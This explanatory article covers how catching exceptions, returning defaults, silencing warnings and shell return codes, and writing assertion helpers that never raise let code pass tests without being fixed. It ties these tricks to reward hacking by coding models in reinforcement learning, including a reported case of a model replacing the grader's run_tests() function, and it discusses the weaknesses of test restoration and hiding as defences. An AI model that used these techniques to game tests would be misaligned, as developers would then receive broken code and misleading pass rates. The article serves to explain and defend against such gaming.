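# Catching every exception and suppressing errors so that tests pass

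## What are exceptions, handlers and tests, and where do they meet?

Error suppression means writing a program so that its failures leave no visible sign. When the code runs into something it cannot deal with, such as a missing file or a word where a number should be, it discards the error and carries on instead of stopping with an error message, often using an invented value in place of the real result. Human programmers do this too, but it has become more important with coding models, the language models that write and edit software. Developers judge and train these models by running tests on their code, and a program that never stops with an error can pass tests it would otherwise fail.

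Understanding how that happens takes a little programming knowledge. Most of it fits into one short function in Python, a widely used programming language.

### Exceptions and handlers

The function reads a list of prices from a file, one price to a line, and returns their average.

```python
def average_price(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        prices = [float(line) for line in f]
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
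```

This works as long as the file exists and contains numbers. If the file is missing, the second line fails and Python raises an exception, a signal that the program could not complete an operation. Each exception has a type, which gives a first idea of what went wrong. A missing file produces a `FileNotFoundError`. A line reading "n/a" produces a `ValueError` because Python cannot turn that text into a number. An empty file produces a `ZeroDivisionError` because the last line divides by a count of zero.

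When Python raises an exception, the function stops at that point without returning a value. The exception passes to the caller, which is the function that asked for the average. If the caller has no code to handle it, the exception passes to the caller's caller, and so on. If no caller handles it, the whole program stops and prints an error message with a trace of the calls that led to the problem. Programmers call this an uncaught or unhandled exception, or a crash.

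A handler is code that runs in response to an exception. In Python, the programmer puts the operation that might fail under `try` and the response under `except` (many other languages use `try` and `catch`). The handler doesn't have to be in the function that raises the exception. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* gives an example in which a function divides one by zero and a handler in the calling code catches the exception.

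Suppose that the prices come from a shop that issues no list on days when it is closed. A missing file is then an ordinary event, and the caller can plan for it:

```python
def daily_line(path):
    try:
        return "Average price: " + str(average_price(path))
    except FileNotFoundError:
        return "Closed today, no price list"
```

This is a narrow handler, with one named exception and one planned response. A list with "n/a" in it still raises a `ValueError`. The handler doesn't name that type, so the exception travels up, the program stops, and somebody finds out that the list has a bad line.

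Replacing `FileNotFoundError` with `Exception` creates a broad handler, one that catches every exception or nearly every one. In Python, a handler for one exception type also catches that type's descendants, and `Exception` is the ancestor of nearly all the other types. The few others mostly tell a program to end, as when a user presses Control-C. With the broad handler, the function returns "Closed today, no price list" when the shop is closed, when the list contains "n/a" and when the list is empty. It also does so if a programmer misspells `prices` in the last line of `average_price`. That mistake raises a `NameError` on every day that the shop is open, so the report always shows the shop as closed and the program never crashes.

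The Python tutorial recommends naming exception types as specifically as possible and letting unexpected exceptions propagate. It says the most common pattern for catching `Exception` is to print or log the exception and then re-raise it, so that a caller can also handle it. A broad handler that does this does not hide the error. A handler swallows an error when it catches an exception without fixing the problem, reporting it or passing it on. If it also returns a default, cached or invented value without telling the caller that a failure occurred, the result is a silent fallback, like the false closing notice above.

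### Tests, and the two ways they fail

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program on a known input and checks what comes out. For `average_price`, a programmer might make a small file containing the numbers 10 and 20 and write:

```python
def test_average_price():
    assert average_price("two_prices.txt") == 15
```

The second line is an assertion, a statement that fails the test if its condition is false. If the function divided by one too many, it would return 10 and the test would fail.

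The test can also fail before it reaches the comparison, if `average_price` raises an exception that nothing catches. According to *unittest* in the Python documentation, Python's standard testing tool counts a false assertion as a "failure" and any other exception as an "error". The tool signals a false assertion by raising an exception of its own, so a broad handler around an assertion can catch that exception and hide the failure. SonarSource's *Java static code analysis*, a catalogue of automated checks for Java code, lists a version of this arrangement as a bug.

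A test can also require an exception. An example on the same Python page passes only if splitting text with a number as the separator raises a `TypeError`. A programmer could likewise write a test that requires `average_price` to raise a `FileNotFoundError` when the file is missing. Code that suppresses the error fails such a test because the exception never reaches it, but somebody has to think of writing the test.

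A test runner is a program that executes a collection of tests, called a test suite, and reports the results. It usually summarizes them as a pass rate, the share of tests that pass, so 47 out of 50 is 94%. The pass rate doesn't measure how much each test checked, and a test with ten assertions counts the same as a test with none. In one example in the Python documentation, the runner skips all four tests and its report still ends in "OK", with the number of skipped tests in brackets.

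### Tests as a training reward

Developers also use the same machinery to train coding models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For repairs to existing software, the scoring procedure is commonly a test suite, because developers can build and run tests automatically in very large numbers. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small, four-billion-parameter model this way on around 1,500 tasks. In each attempt, the model gets a description of a problem and a copy of a repository, which contains all the files that make up a software project. It reads files, edits them and runs commands until it is finished, and the training system then runs the task's tests on the resulting files. An attempt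 that does not pass gets no reward. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and the algorithm compares their rewards.

Such tasks use two kinds of tests, a convention that comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each problem began as an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers had already resolved with a patch (a set of edits) and some new tests. Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests before and after applying the developers' patch. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the patch and passed after it, and they show whether a fix works. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times, and they show whether a fix has broken something else. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check that what already worked still does. The developers' patch, known as the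 gold patch, is the reference solution, and the model does not see it.

A model resolves a task only if all of these tests pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) makes explicit that this rule counts a partial fix as unsuccessful, just like a patch that breaks other features. Training rewards are sometimes more gradual. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the reward is the fraction of target checks that pass, but it falls to zero if a single pass-to-pass test fails. Both schemes record each test only as a pass or a fail, with no separate category for a crash. Jimenez and colleagues dropped tasks from their benchmark if the first run showed certain errors typical of missing names, and otherwise sorted every test result into one of two states. A test that crashed before the fix therefore went into the same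 fail-to-pass list as a test that found a wrong number.

Passing tests is only a stand-in for what a developer wants. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing the task the score was designed to measure, which in coding means passing the tests without solving the problem. Researchers differ on what counts as reward hacking. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) treats it as a special case of the false positive, a wrong solution that the tests accept. They attribute ordinary false positives to gaps in the tests and reserve the term reward hacking for an agent that actively exploits a shortcut, for instance by finding the official fix on the internet. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) defines an exploit by behaviour alone, as any patch that passes the tests and behaves differently from the gold patch.

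Error suppression fits the second definition more easily than the first. A model that wraps a failing line in a broad handler has not stolen an answer, and it may only be reproducing a habit common in the code it learned from. It is hard to tell from the patch alone whether this is active exploitation. The distinction makes little difference for training, because the reward depends on the test results, whatever led the model to write the handler.

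### What a test catches without an assertion

Without its assertion, the test above would only call `average_price("two_prices.txt")` and ignore the answer. It would still fail if the function raised an exception, but it would pass if the function returned 10, minus 4 or nothing at all. It would then be a crash-only test, meaning one that passes whenever the code runs to the end without an exception. SonarSource has a rule against tests without assertions for this reason. The *Unknown Test* entry in the Test Smell Catalog, a list of common weaknesses in test code, describes the same behaviour in JUnit, the standard testing tool for Java.

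A test with an assertion may be hardly any stronger than one without. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs from scratch, uses automatic rules to flag weak tests. The rules give the highest severity, meaning that a trivially incorrect program would probably pass, to tests without assertions and to tests that assert only that the return code is zero. The return code is a number that a program gives the operating system when it ends. Zero conventionally means that the program ended normally, so this assertion amounts to checking whether the program crashed.

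Suppressing errors can make tests pass because an uncaught exception fails a test automatically, whereas a wrong value fails it only if someone has written an assertion that the value violates.

The reason is that recognising a wrong result takes more knowledge than recognising a crash. Testers call any procedure for deciding whether a program has behaved correctly a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, classes crash detection as an implicit oracle, which needs neither a specification nor any knowledge of the program's purpose. It works for nearly all software, though in some programs a crash is acceptable or even intended. Fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program random inputs and waits for it to crash, depends on this oracle. No comparable oracle exists for a wrong average. Somebody has to supply the right one, or at least a rule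 that the right one obeys, and in much of industrial testing a person must do this by hand.

People and models can also write assertions that look thorough and still miss the fault. *SWE Atlas* (2026) measures how well coding agents write tests by running those tests against deliberately broken code. In one task, based on the open-source document manager paperless-ngx, the broken version replaces the body of a function that handles incoming mail with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 wrote a test for the case in which the program has already seen all the messages. The test made three assertions, including that the result was 0, and all three are also true of the broken function. The broken function raises no exceptions either, so the test passes.

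Many real bug reports begin with a crash, and in those cases a model in training can take advantage of the gap. Kim and colleagues describe a task from a Python library for sorting data into ranges. A user who asks for a range covering the whole data set gets a `ValueError`, when the library should accept the request and mark no data points as outliers. A fail-to-pass test that only makes the request would pass as soon as the `ValueError` disappeared. The test also needs an assertion about the outliers to check that they are right.

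## How does swallowing an error turn a failing test into a passing one?

After a handler swallows an exception, an ordinary test can fail only if an assertion fails. The test therefore passes if and only if the values and state the handler leaves behind satisfy every assertion that runs afterwards.

A handler that suppresses an exception usually returns a value, but it can also leave a variable unset or a file partly written. If any of these causes another exception later, the test still crashes. A test that only checks for crashes passes as long as the program runs to the end, but a test that requires the exception fails whatever value the handler returns.

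When an exception handler returns a default value, the test passes if it accepts that value. A test that only checks for crashes accepts any result, a test that the result is a number accepts any number, and a test for an exact number accepts only that number.

### One function and four tests

Suppose that a shop's catalogue program uses this function to turn the text of a price into a number:

```python
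def parse_price(text):
    return float(text)
```

It works for "45.50". For "1,299" it raises a `ValueError`, because Python does not accept the comma. The suite has four tests, written for pytest, a popular testing tool for Python:

```python
def test_catalogue_loads():
    load_catalogue("shop.csv")

def test_price_is_a_float():
    assert isinstance(parse_price("1,299"), float)

def test_price_is_right():
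    assert parse_price("1,299") == 1299.0

def test_nonsense_is_rejected():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        parse_price("abc")
```

`load_catalogue` calls `parse_price` on every line of the file, and one of those lines contains "1,299". The last test passes only if the function raises a `ValueError`. A suppressing patch and a real fix might look like this:

```python
def parse_price(text):        # suppression
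    try:
        return float(text)
    except Exception:
        return 0.0

def parse_price(text):        # real fix
    return float(text.replace(",", ""))
```

| Test | Original code | Broad handler returning 0.0 | Real fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue loads | fails | passes | passes |
| Result is a float | fails | passes | passes |
| Result equals 1299.0 | fails | fails | passes |
| "abc" raises `ValueError` | passes | fails | passes |
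| Total | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The handler doubles the pass rate, but the shop now lists its most expensive item at a price of zero. The handler also breaks something that worked, because "abc" used to cause an error and now counts as a price of zero. If the suite had only the first two tests, the handler would take it from 0 of 2 passing to 2 of 2. The real fix would do the same, so the test results would be identical.

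Adding assertions helps only if they reject the default value the handler returns. A test that the price is not negative accepts 0.0, and a test that it is above zero still accepts 1.0. Even an exact comparison can miss the error if the correct result is a common default. Programmers often test the empty case, where the correct result is 0, `None`, an empty list or an empty string, and handlers tend to return the same values. This is how the broken mail function in *SWE Atlas*, which returned 0, passed a test expecting 0.

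How much reward the handler receives in training depends on how the developers score test results. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on programming puzzles with two kinds of reward. Both gave 0.5 points for code that compiles. The standard reward added 3 points if every test passed, and the fractional reward added 3 points multiplied by the fraction of tests passed. On the four tests above, the standard reward would give the original code and the handler 0.5 points each, and the real fix 3.5. The fractional reward would give them 1.25, 2.0 and 3.5. Because the fractional reward scores the handler above the broken code, a training algorithm that compares attempts within a group would reinforce the handler whenever no attempt in the group found the real fix. With only the two weak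 tests, the handler gets the full 3.5 points under both rewards.

### When one crash costs the rest of the run

The gain can be much larger if a single run of the program covers many tests. Some graders for programming exercises give the program a file of inputs, let it print one answer per line and compare the lines with the expected ones:

```python
for line in open("inputs.txt"):
    print(solve(line))
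```

Suppose that the file has 20 inputs and that `solve` is right on all of them except the fifth, where it raises an exception. The program stops after printing four lines. The grader finds nothing to compare with the other 16 answers and reports 4 of 20 passed. Now add a handler:

```python
for line in open("inputs.txt"):
    try:
        print(solve(line))
    except Exception:
        print(-1)
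```

The program prints a wrong answer for the fifth input, continues, and scores 19 of 20. The 15 extra passes are correct answers that `solve` could already compute, but the crash had ended the run before it reached them. If the expected fifth answer is -1, which puzzles often use to mean "no solution", the program scores 20 of 20.

This jump depends as much on the grader as on the program. If the grader restarted the program for each input, the original code would already pass 19 of 20 tests, and the handler could gain at most one. If the grader stopped at the first failing test, it would count four passes with or without the handler, unless -1 was the correct answer. Wong and colleagues had to turn off early stopping because their fractional reward needed a result from every test. An all-or-nothing reward is the same for 4 passes as for 19. The incentive to swallow errors is therefore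 greatest when many inputs share a process and the reward is the fraction of tests passed.

### What a crash finds without any assertion

Much of the evidence suggests that tests rely heavily on crashes to detect faults, so suppressing errors matters more than it would if they relied mainly on assertions. In their survey, Barr and colleagues class crash detection as an implicit oracle. They define an oracle as sound if it accepts only correct behaviour and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. Crash detection is nearly complete, because correct programs seldom crash, but it is far from sound, because a program can be wrong in many ways without crashing. When code swallows an error, the fault no longer causes a crash, so it joins the larger group of faults that crash detection accepts.

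The same survey explains that the crash check is so useful despite this because the rule that a program should not crash usually holds for all inputs, whereas an explicit expectation tends to cover a few. An assertion about "1,299" does not cover "2,450", but the catalogue test fails if any line in the file causes an uncaught exception, including one that nobody thought of. A broad handler removes that protection for every line.

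In *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* (2023), Hossain, Filieri and colleagues measured how many faults tests expose through uncaught exceptions alone. They planted 51,000 faults in 25 large Java systems and generated test inputs with a tool called EvoSuite. Uncaught exceptions alone exposed about 20,500 of the faults. EvoSuite's assertions exposed another 9,814, and assertions from a neural network, TOGA, exposed 105 more. About two-thirds of the faults the tests found therefore needed no assertion. The researchers also re-examined 57 real bugs that an earlier evaluation had credited to TOGA, and found that 38 of them were exposed because the program crashed while the test was still setting up its input.

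The tests were machine-written, and the figures do not measure what would happen if the programs swallowed their exceptions. Some of the 20,500 faults would leave a wrong value that an assertion could catch, so two-thirds is an upper limit, though a high one, on what suppression could hide from those suites.

Developers can easily overlook this dependence because the usual measures of a test suite do not reveal it. These include coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, and the mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that make some test fail. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites work by the software-testing researchers Schuler and Zeller on a parser whose tests covered 83% of its statements but never checked a parsed result. Schuler and Zeller warned that programs without oracles can still get a high mutation score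 "by relying on uncontrolled implicit checks". The 2026 paper reports the same weakness in its own tests of whether a program refuses bad input. Those tests counted any nonzero exit code as a correct refusal, so an unrelated crash would also have passed. `test_nonsense_is_rejected` would have the same flaw if it accepted any exception instead of a `ValueError`.

Assertions can't be relied on to catch an error that a handler suppresses. In *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, Baral and Offutt describe four steps by which a test reveals a fault. Execution reaches the faulty code, the code puts a wrong value into the program's state, the wrong value spreads to the final state, and the assertions check the part of that state that is wrong. An uncaught exception fails the test without the last step, because the runner reports it whatever the assertions check. Once the exception is suppressed,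 the test fails only if its assertions check the affected part of the state, and people often write assertions that don't. In Baral and Offutt's preliminary data, 28 of the 93 tests that made a program produce wrong output still passed. Full-time software testers wrote 17 of the 93, and nine of those passed. These samples are small, but in the larger studies that followed, between 39% and 95% of tests were blind in this way. One of the paper's examples is a test of a sorting function that checks only whether the output is in order. It accepts `[0,0,0]` as the sorted form of `[5,3,4]`, and it would also accept the empty list that a handler might return.

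### Repairs that only have to stop a crash

Crash-only checking is most explicit in security repair. Researchers typically start from an input that crashes a program, often one found by fuzzing, and ask a model for a patch. The basic check is to run the input again. According to *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026), fuzzing oracles detect crashes, hangs and memory-checker alarms but can miss silent semantic errors.

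Meta's AutoPatchBench benchmark (2025) shows how far this check can mislead. A patch generator asked a model for a fix, compiled it and replayed the crashing input. If the program still crashed, the generator sent the error message back to the model and tried again. On 113 of the simpler cases, with several models from 2024 and 2025, around 60% ended with a patch that compiled and stopped the crash. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared its internal state with that of the correctly repaired program. Only 5% to 11% of the cases had a patch that passed both checks. Security experts reviewed 44 of one model's patches that had passed the fuzzing and accepted five.

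Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, found a smaller gap using a stricter basic check, which included the project's existing tests as well as the crashing input. They ran three repair systems on 209 vulnerabilities from 20 projects. More than 40% of the patches that passed the basic check failed the new tests that the developers had written along with their own fix. In one PHP case, the call `range(9.9, '0')` crashed the interpreter. The developers' test expects ten numbers counting down from 9.9. The generated patch instead makes the call raise an error without crashing the interpreter, which is enough to pass both the crash replay and the old tests.

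Neither figure measures how often patches suppress errors. A patch can fail the stronger tests for many reasons, and the PHP patch does report an error, but for a request that should have worked. *CodeMechanic* (2026) comes closer to a direct count. It reports a manual audit of patches that had passed the crash replay, which identified those that prevent the illegal memory access but may silently mishandle malformed input, sometimes by discarding or truncating it. Of the patches that were accepted in the audit as working mitigations, these made up four of the 23 from one system, PatchAgent, and six of the 17 from another, San2Patch.

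### The forms that suppression takes

A try block with a default is only one way to hide an error. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), a study of tests that language models write to reproduce bugs, uses the term "symptom suppression" for a patch that removes the signal a test inspects but leaves the bug in place. Its examples include swallowed exceptions, silenced warnings and silenced error output, each of which gets past a particular kind of check.

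The plainest is a bare `except` with `pass`, the Python instruction to do nothing:

```python
try:
    update_stock(order)
except:
    pass
```

A bare `except` catches more than `except Exception`, including the exceptions used to end a program. It hides failures from tests that check only for crashes, provided the code performs an action whose result no later line needs, such as saving a file or updating a record. It works less well around a calculation, because if the failed line should have set a variable, the next line that uses the variable raises a new exception.

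Returning a default solves that problem, and a log entry makes the handler look more responsible:

```python
try:
    return float(text)
except Exception as e:
    logger.warning("Could not parse %r: %s", text, e)
    return 0.0
```

Code that logs the error and returns 0.0 passes tests that check only the result's type or a loose range. The log entry helps a person who reads the log, but an ordinary test does not examine it, and the calling code receives 0.0 with nothing to mark it as a failure.

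Some code avoids the exception before it arises, so there is no handler to find. In Python, `item["price"]` raises a `KeyError` if the item has no price, while `item.get("price", 0)` returns 0. `getattr` does the same for the attributes of an object. JavaScript has an operator, `?.`, that gives an undefined value where the program would otherwise stop because part of a chain is missing:

```python
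price = item.get("price", 0)
currency = getattr(item, "currency", "EUR")
```

```javascript
const city = order?.customer?.address?.city ?? "unknown";
```

Filling in a default value when a field is missing is normal for optional fields. When the field is required, the default turns corrupt data or a misspelled field name into a plausible record. That record then passes structural tests, such as one that checks that every record has a price, a currency and a city.

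A program may also invent a whole data set after a failed load:

```python
def load_prices(path):
    try:
        return [float(line) for line in open(path)]
    except Exception:
        return [19.99, 24.50, 5.00]  # sample data
```

An empty list would fail a test that checks for at least one price, or for an average between 5 and 100. The sample data passes both, so it gets past plausibility checks that catch simpler defaults. If the invented numbers also match those in the test file, they pass exact comparisons too and become a hardcoded answer.

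Warnings need another technique, because a warning is a message that does not stop the program. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, issues one when a program averages an empty list, and returns a special value meaning "not a number". The lines below discard the message and keep the value:

```python
with warnings.catch_warnings():
    warnings.simplefilter("ignore")
    average = np.mean(prices)
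```

Suppressing a warning can make a failing test pass if the test checks that no warning appears, or if the developers have told Python to treat every warning as an error during the test run. The calculation that triggered the warning is still as wrong as before.

Static checks examine the code without running it. A linter searches for suspicious patterns, and a type checker looks for operations on the wrong kind of value. A comment can switch off either of them for one line:

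```python
total = price + shipping  # type: ignore
```

If `shipping` can be missing, the type checker would normally report this line. The comment suppresses the report, so the project passes a rule that it must contain no type errors. The program does not change, so it still crashes when `shipping` is missing, and a single test of that case would find the bug.

Suppressing a warning is sometimes right, because static checkers raise false alarms. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that repairs the code if it judges a warning genuine and suppresses the warning if not. A model can also silence a checker by adding code. *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (2025) compares its method for fixing reports of possible null values in Java with two simpler approaches. It attributes an advantage of the simpler approaches mainly to their aggressive use of guard conditions and explicit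 `throw` statements, which silence the reports without addressing their cause. A `throw` raises an exception at run time rather than swallowing one, and in one of the paper's examples the added code breaks the program at a call site.

In the shell, the command line through which agents run programs, the signal to get rid of is the return code:

```bash
python import_prices.py 2>/dev/null || true
```

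The first addition throws away error messages. The second runs the command `true`, which always succeeds, whenever the import fails, so the whole line returns the code for success. Automated build steps then pass despite the failure, as does any test that checks only for a zero return code, like those that *ProgramBench* flags as weak. Theory Delta's warning to developers, *Error suppression patterns common in scripts will silently break your agent* (2026), adds two less obvious forms. The setting `set +e` makes a script continue after a failed command, and a pipeline such as `failing_command | grep pattern` returns the code of its last command, `grep`. An agent that runs such a line also loses the evidence of failure, because it receives only the return code and the printed output.

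Even a test that requires an exception can pass without the bug being fixed. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* includes patches that catch the bug's exception and raise one of the type the test expects instead. For example, if `parse_price` wrongly raised a `TypeError` for some input, three lines of code could convert every `TypeError` into a `ValueError`, whether or not the input was at fault.

It is harder to measure how often real tests accept patches that suppress errors. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* had a model write 280 incorrect patches for each bug, 56 of them by suppressing symptoms and the rest by methods such as fixing only part of the problem. It then ran them against 1,104 tests that other models had written from the bug reports, all of which failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix. Even so, about 20% of the patches passed the median test but failed the developers' own test.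 That figure combines all five kinds of patch, and the model could see both tests when it wrote them, so 20% is not the share of suppressing patches that would pass in ordinary use. Giving an agent one of the stricter half of these tests raised its repair success rate by 8.5 percentage points, while giving it one of the laxer half did not help.

### Suppression in the checking code

The code that does the checking can swallow errors as well, as when a handler around an assertion catches the exception that a false one raises:

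```python
def test_price_is_right():
    try:
        assert parse_price("1,299") == 1299.0
    except Exception:
        pass
```

This test cannot fail, whether `parse_price` crashes, returns 0.0 or returns the right price. Kim and colleagues list a `try` and `pass` around a test's only assertion as one sign that a model is presenting an empty test as proof of its fix. They treat this as a problem of honest reporting, not a way to raise the score, because a model's own tests don't count towards the grade in their set-up.

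A helper function can have the same effect without any handler. Programmers often wrap comparisons in a function that prints a readable message:

```python
def assertEqual(actual, expected):
    if actual != expected:
        print("Mismatch:", actual, "should be", expected)
```

The standard `assertEqual` function raises an exception when two values differ. If a helper instead prints a line and returns normally, a runner that relies on exceptions to detect failures reports a pass. Wong and colleagues saw their model write helpers of this kind, named `assertEqual` or `checkEqual`, during training. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, and if the model defined a function with that name, it replaced the real one. Some of the replacements returned at once. Others looked like tests but used helpers that never raised an exception, or printed test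 values without comparing them. The helpers were part of a larger exploit in which the model took over the evaluation, but the same helper in an ordinary test file would pass wrong code just as reliably.

These cases pass because test tools commonly count a test as passed if it has not reported a failure, as *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) points out. A test can therefore pass even if its assertions never run. In *Rotten Green Tests* (2019), Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues searched 19,905 tests in mature projects written in the programming language Pharo and found 294 such tests, some at least five years old. An earlier analysis, *Rotten Green Tests A First Analysis*, notes that these tests do nothing to establish that code is valid "beyond checking that the code does not crash".

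Suppression in the program can switch off a sound test in exactly this way. Consider a test that goes through the catalogue and checks every price:

```python
def test_all_prices_positive():
    for item in load_catalogue("shop.csv"):
        assert item.price > 0
```

If a handler in `load_catalogue` returns an empty list, the test's loop runs zero times, so the assertion inside it never runs and the test passes. An error can also be swallowed when a test gives the program a function that contains an assertion. Suppose the program notifies a list of listeners about each new price and wraps every call in `except Exception: pass`, so that one faulty listener cannot stop the others. If a test's listener asserts `price == 1299.0` and the price is wrong, the assertion raises an exception, which the program's handler discards. The assertion is exact and does run, but its failure never reaches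 the test runner, so the test can pass.

### Why restoring the tests does not help

The usual defence against a model that edits tests is to restore the original tests before grading. In the set-up that Kim and colleagues describe, the grading program discards the model's changes to every file in the hidden test patch, applies that patch and then runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Deleting an assertion from one of those files, or adding an exception handler or a helper that checks nothing, therefore gains the model nothing, and Kim and colleagues record such edits as attempts that cannot work. The grading program does not restore files outside the patch, so a weakened test in one of them stays weakened during grading.

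This protection does not cover a handler in the program itself. The grading program cannot discard the model's changes to `parse_price`, because those changes are the submission. When the restored tests call the function, the handler catches the exception that the original code would have raised, and the function returns 0.0. The unmodified `test_price_is_a_float` therefore passes. Checking that no test file has changed does not help either, since the model did not need to change one.

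Hiding the tests is a better defence, but it only partly works. A model that can't read the tests doesn't know which value they expect, so returning a default such as 0.0 will fail an exact comparison. But almost any sensible default will pass a test that checks only that the code doesn't crash, or only the type or structure of the result. The bug report also often quotes the exception, so the model knows which one to suppress.

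Kim and colleagues count a broad handler in the program as reward hacking in itself if it suppresses the reported failure instead of addressing the cause. They instruct the model that judges such patches to exempt narrow handlers that fit the cause, especially if the gold patch contains the same one.

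## When is catching an error sound defensive coding, and when is it a cheat?

Most of the constructs used to beat tests in the last section also appear in good software. Programmers have honest reasons to catch exceptions, fill in defaults and ignore warnings, because many programs must cope with trouble that their authors cannot prevent. Defensive coding means writing code with a planned response to bad input and failing dependencies, which are things outside the program that it relies on, such as a database or another company's server. Reviewers therefore can't stop error suppression by forbidding handlers. They have to tell a sound handler from a cheat, and every simple way of doing so fails in some cases.

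### The case for carrying on

A shop's website might build each product page from a dozen services that supply details such as the price, stock level and customer reviews. If the review service stops answering and nothing handles the exception, the whole page fails, and the shop can't sell anything until someone repairs a feature that few buyers needed. If a handler leaves out the reviews, the page still works. The system gives up a minor function to keep the main one, which engineers call graceful degradation.

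A public service also has to accept input from strangers. If one malformed request can crash the program, anyone who discovers this can crash it repeatedly. Servers therefore commonly wrap each request in an exception handler, so that the sender of a bad request gets an error message and other users are unaffected.

Neither argument supports a handler that has no defined way to deal with the error. The secure-coding guide for Python from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) requires that a program continue after an exception "only with formally specified behavior". The handler must either recover from the problem or raise an exception again with more information.

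### Ignoring errors on purpose

Rinard, Cadar and colleagues took the case for continuing after an error much further in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (2004). They tested what happens when a program ignores a whole class of its own errors, with no specific plan for any of them.

The class was memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it has reserved for a piece of data. Programs in C, the language of much system software, normally don't check for this. A stray write overwrites neighbouring data, which may crash the program or let an attacker plant instructions in it. Some compilers, the tools that turn C into a runnable program, add checks that stop the program at the first bad access. Rinard and colleagues built a compiler that adds such checks but lets the program continue, discarding bad writes and making up values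 for bad reads.

The made-up values have to vary. Midnight Commander, a file manager, has a loop that sometimes reads past the end of its data looking for a slash, and it would never end if it didn't find one. The compiler therefore supplies all the small whole numbers in turn, with 0 and 1 more often because programs use them most. Eventually one of the numbers matches the slash and the loop ends.

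Rinard and colleagues compiled five widely used programs with known memory errors. The ordinary versions were vulnerable to attack. The table compares a version that stops at the first error with one that ignores errors.

| Program | What triggers the error | Version that stops | Version that ignores the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine (mail reader) | A message with many special characters in its sender line | Exits at start-up, so the user can't read any mail | Shortens the sender line in the message list and shows it in full in the message |
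| Apache (web server) | A web address that a rewriting rule splits into more than ten parts | Loses the process handling the request and starts another | Handles the request correctly |
| Sendmail (mail delivery) | A crafted mail address, and also each routine check for new mail | Exits at start-up | Rejects the crafted address as too long |
| Midnight Commander | An archive containing links, and also a blank line in the settings file | Exits | Shows the links as broken and carries on |
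| Mutt (mail reader) | A mail folder whose name grows too long in conversion | Exits before the user sees anything | Finds no such folder and lets the user open others |

Stopping worked only for Apache, which keeps a pool of processes and replaces any that end. But when several machines flooded the server with the bad request, the version that ignored errors handled about 5.7 times as much ordinary traffic as the version that stopped. Restarting did not help Pine, because the message that had stopped it was still in the mailbox.

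Rinard and colleagues attribute the results to what they call short error propagation distances, meaning that a wrong value soon stops affecting the computation. A server reads a request, answers it and moves on to the next, so an error in one request seldom affects another. In two of the programs, the error was in a calculation that did not affect the result. In the others, ordinary error checks caught the damaged data. Sendmail, for example, rejected the attacker's address as it would any other overlong address. The technique worked partly because earlier programmers had written sound defensive code, whereas a price of 0.0 will be caught only if somebody has written a check for it.

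Some of the surviving programs also gave wrong answers. Midnight Commander showed links as broken, apparently even when it had the target's name right. If a real mail folder's name triggered the error in Mutt, Mutt would wrongly report that the folder did not exist.

The evidence covers five programs, and the researchers judged for themselves whether the results were acceptable, mostly by using the programs in their own work. They ran their project's website on Apache for nine months without seeing a problem. They expect the technique to be a poor fit for numerical programs, because one invented number can spread through a whole calculation. They expect the same for software under development, because nobody depends on the output yet and the people who can fix the fault are at hand.

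The inventors of failure-oblivious computing also worry about a bystander effect, in which developers who rely on a safety net become less careful about their own mistakes. One remedy they suggest is to ban the technique during development, and that ban would cover a coding model that is fixing a bug.

### The case for stopping

Fail-fast is the opposite policy: the program stops visibly at the first broken assumption. Shore, in *Fail Fast*, argues that software that works around errors fails later in mysterious ways, and that failing immediately and visibly makes software more robust, with fewer defects. For example, if `parse_price` raises a `ValueError` on "1,299" in the price list, the error message includes that text. If it returns 0.0, an accountant may notice weeks later that the takings are too low, and nothing in the accounts will show that a comma was the cause.

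Duffy (2014), in *If you're going to fail, do it fast*, describes a programming-language team that strictly applied this principle. In the team's system, a function could declare a condition on its input, such as a number being within a certain range, and any violation counted as a bug and stopped the program. In .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, programmers usually write the same check as an `if` that raises an exception, which any handler further up the call chain can suppress. Duffy estimated that 90% of the exceptions in .NET came from conditions that would have stopped the program in the team's system.

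Failing fast is awkward when the person who meets the failure can't see the code. A reader, Dave Kipfer, gave Shore the example of a settings file with several missing entries. The program stops at the first, the user adds it, the program stops at the next, and so on. In *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, Shore (2005) agreed that the original article should have covered this. Stopping at the first missing entry is fine if only developers edit the file. If users edit it, Shore would write a scanner that reports all the problems at once, and would keep the fail-fast checks in case the scanner has a bug.

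A service can also keep running when an error stops only a small part of it. Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004) observe in *Microreboot* that rebooting cures a significant share of failures in large internet systems, even when nobody knows the cause. To make this less disruptive, they propose restarting small pieces and separating the recovery of a process from the recovery of its data. The Pine example shows the limit of this approach, since restarting doesn't help when the error is still in the data.

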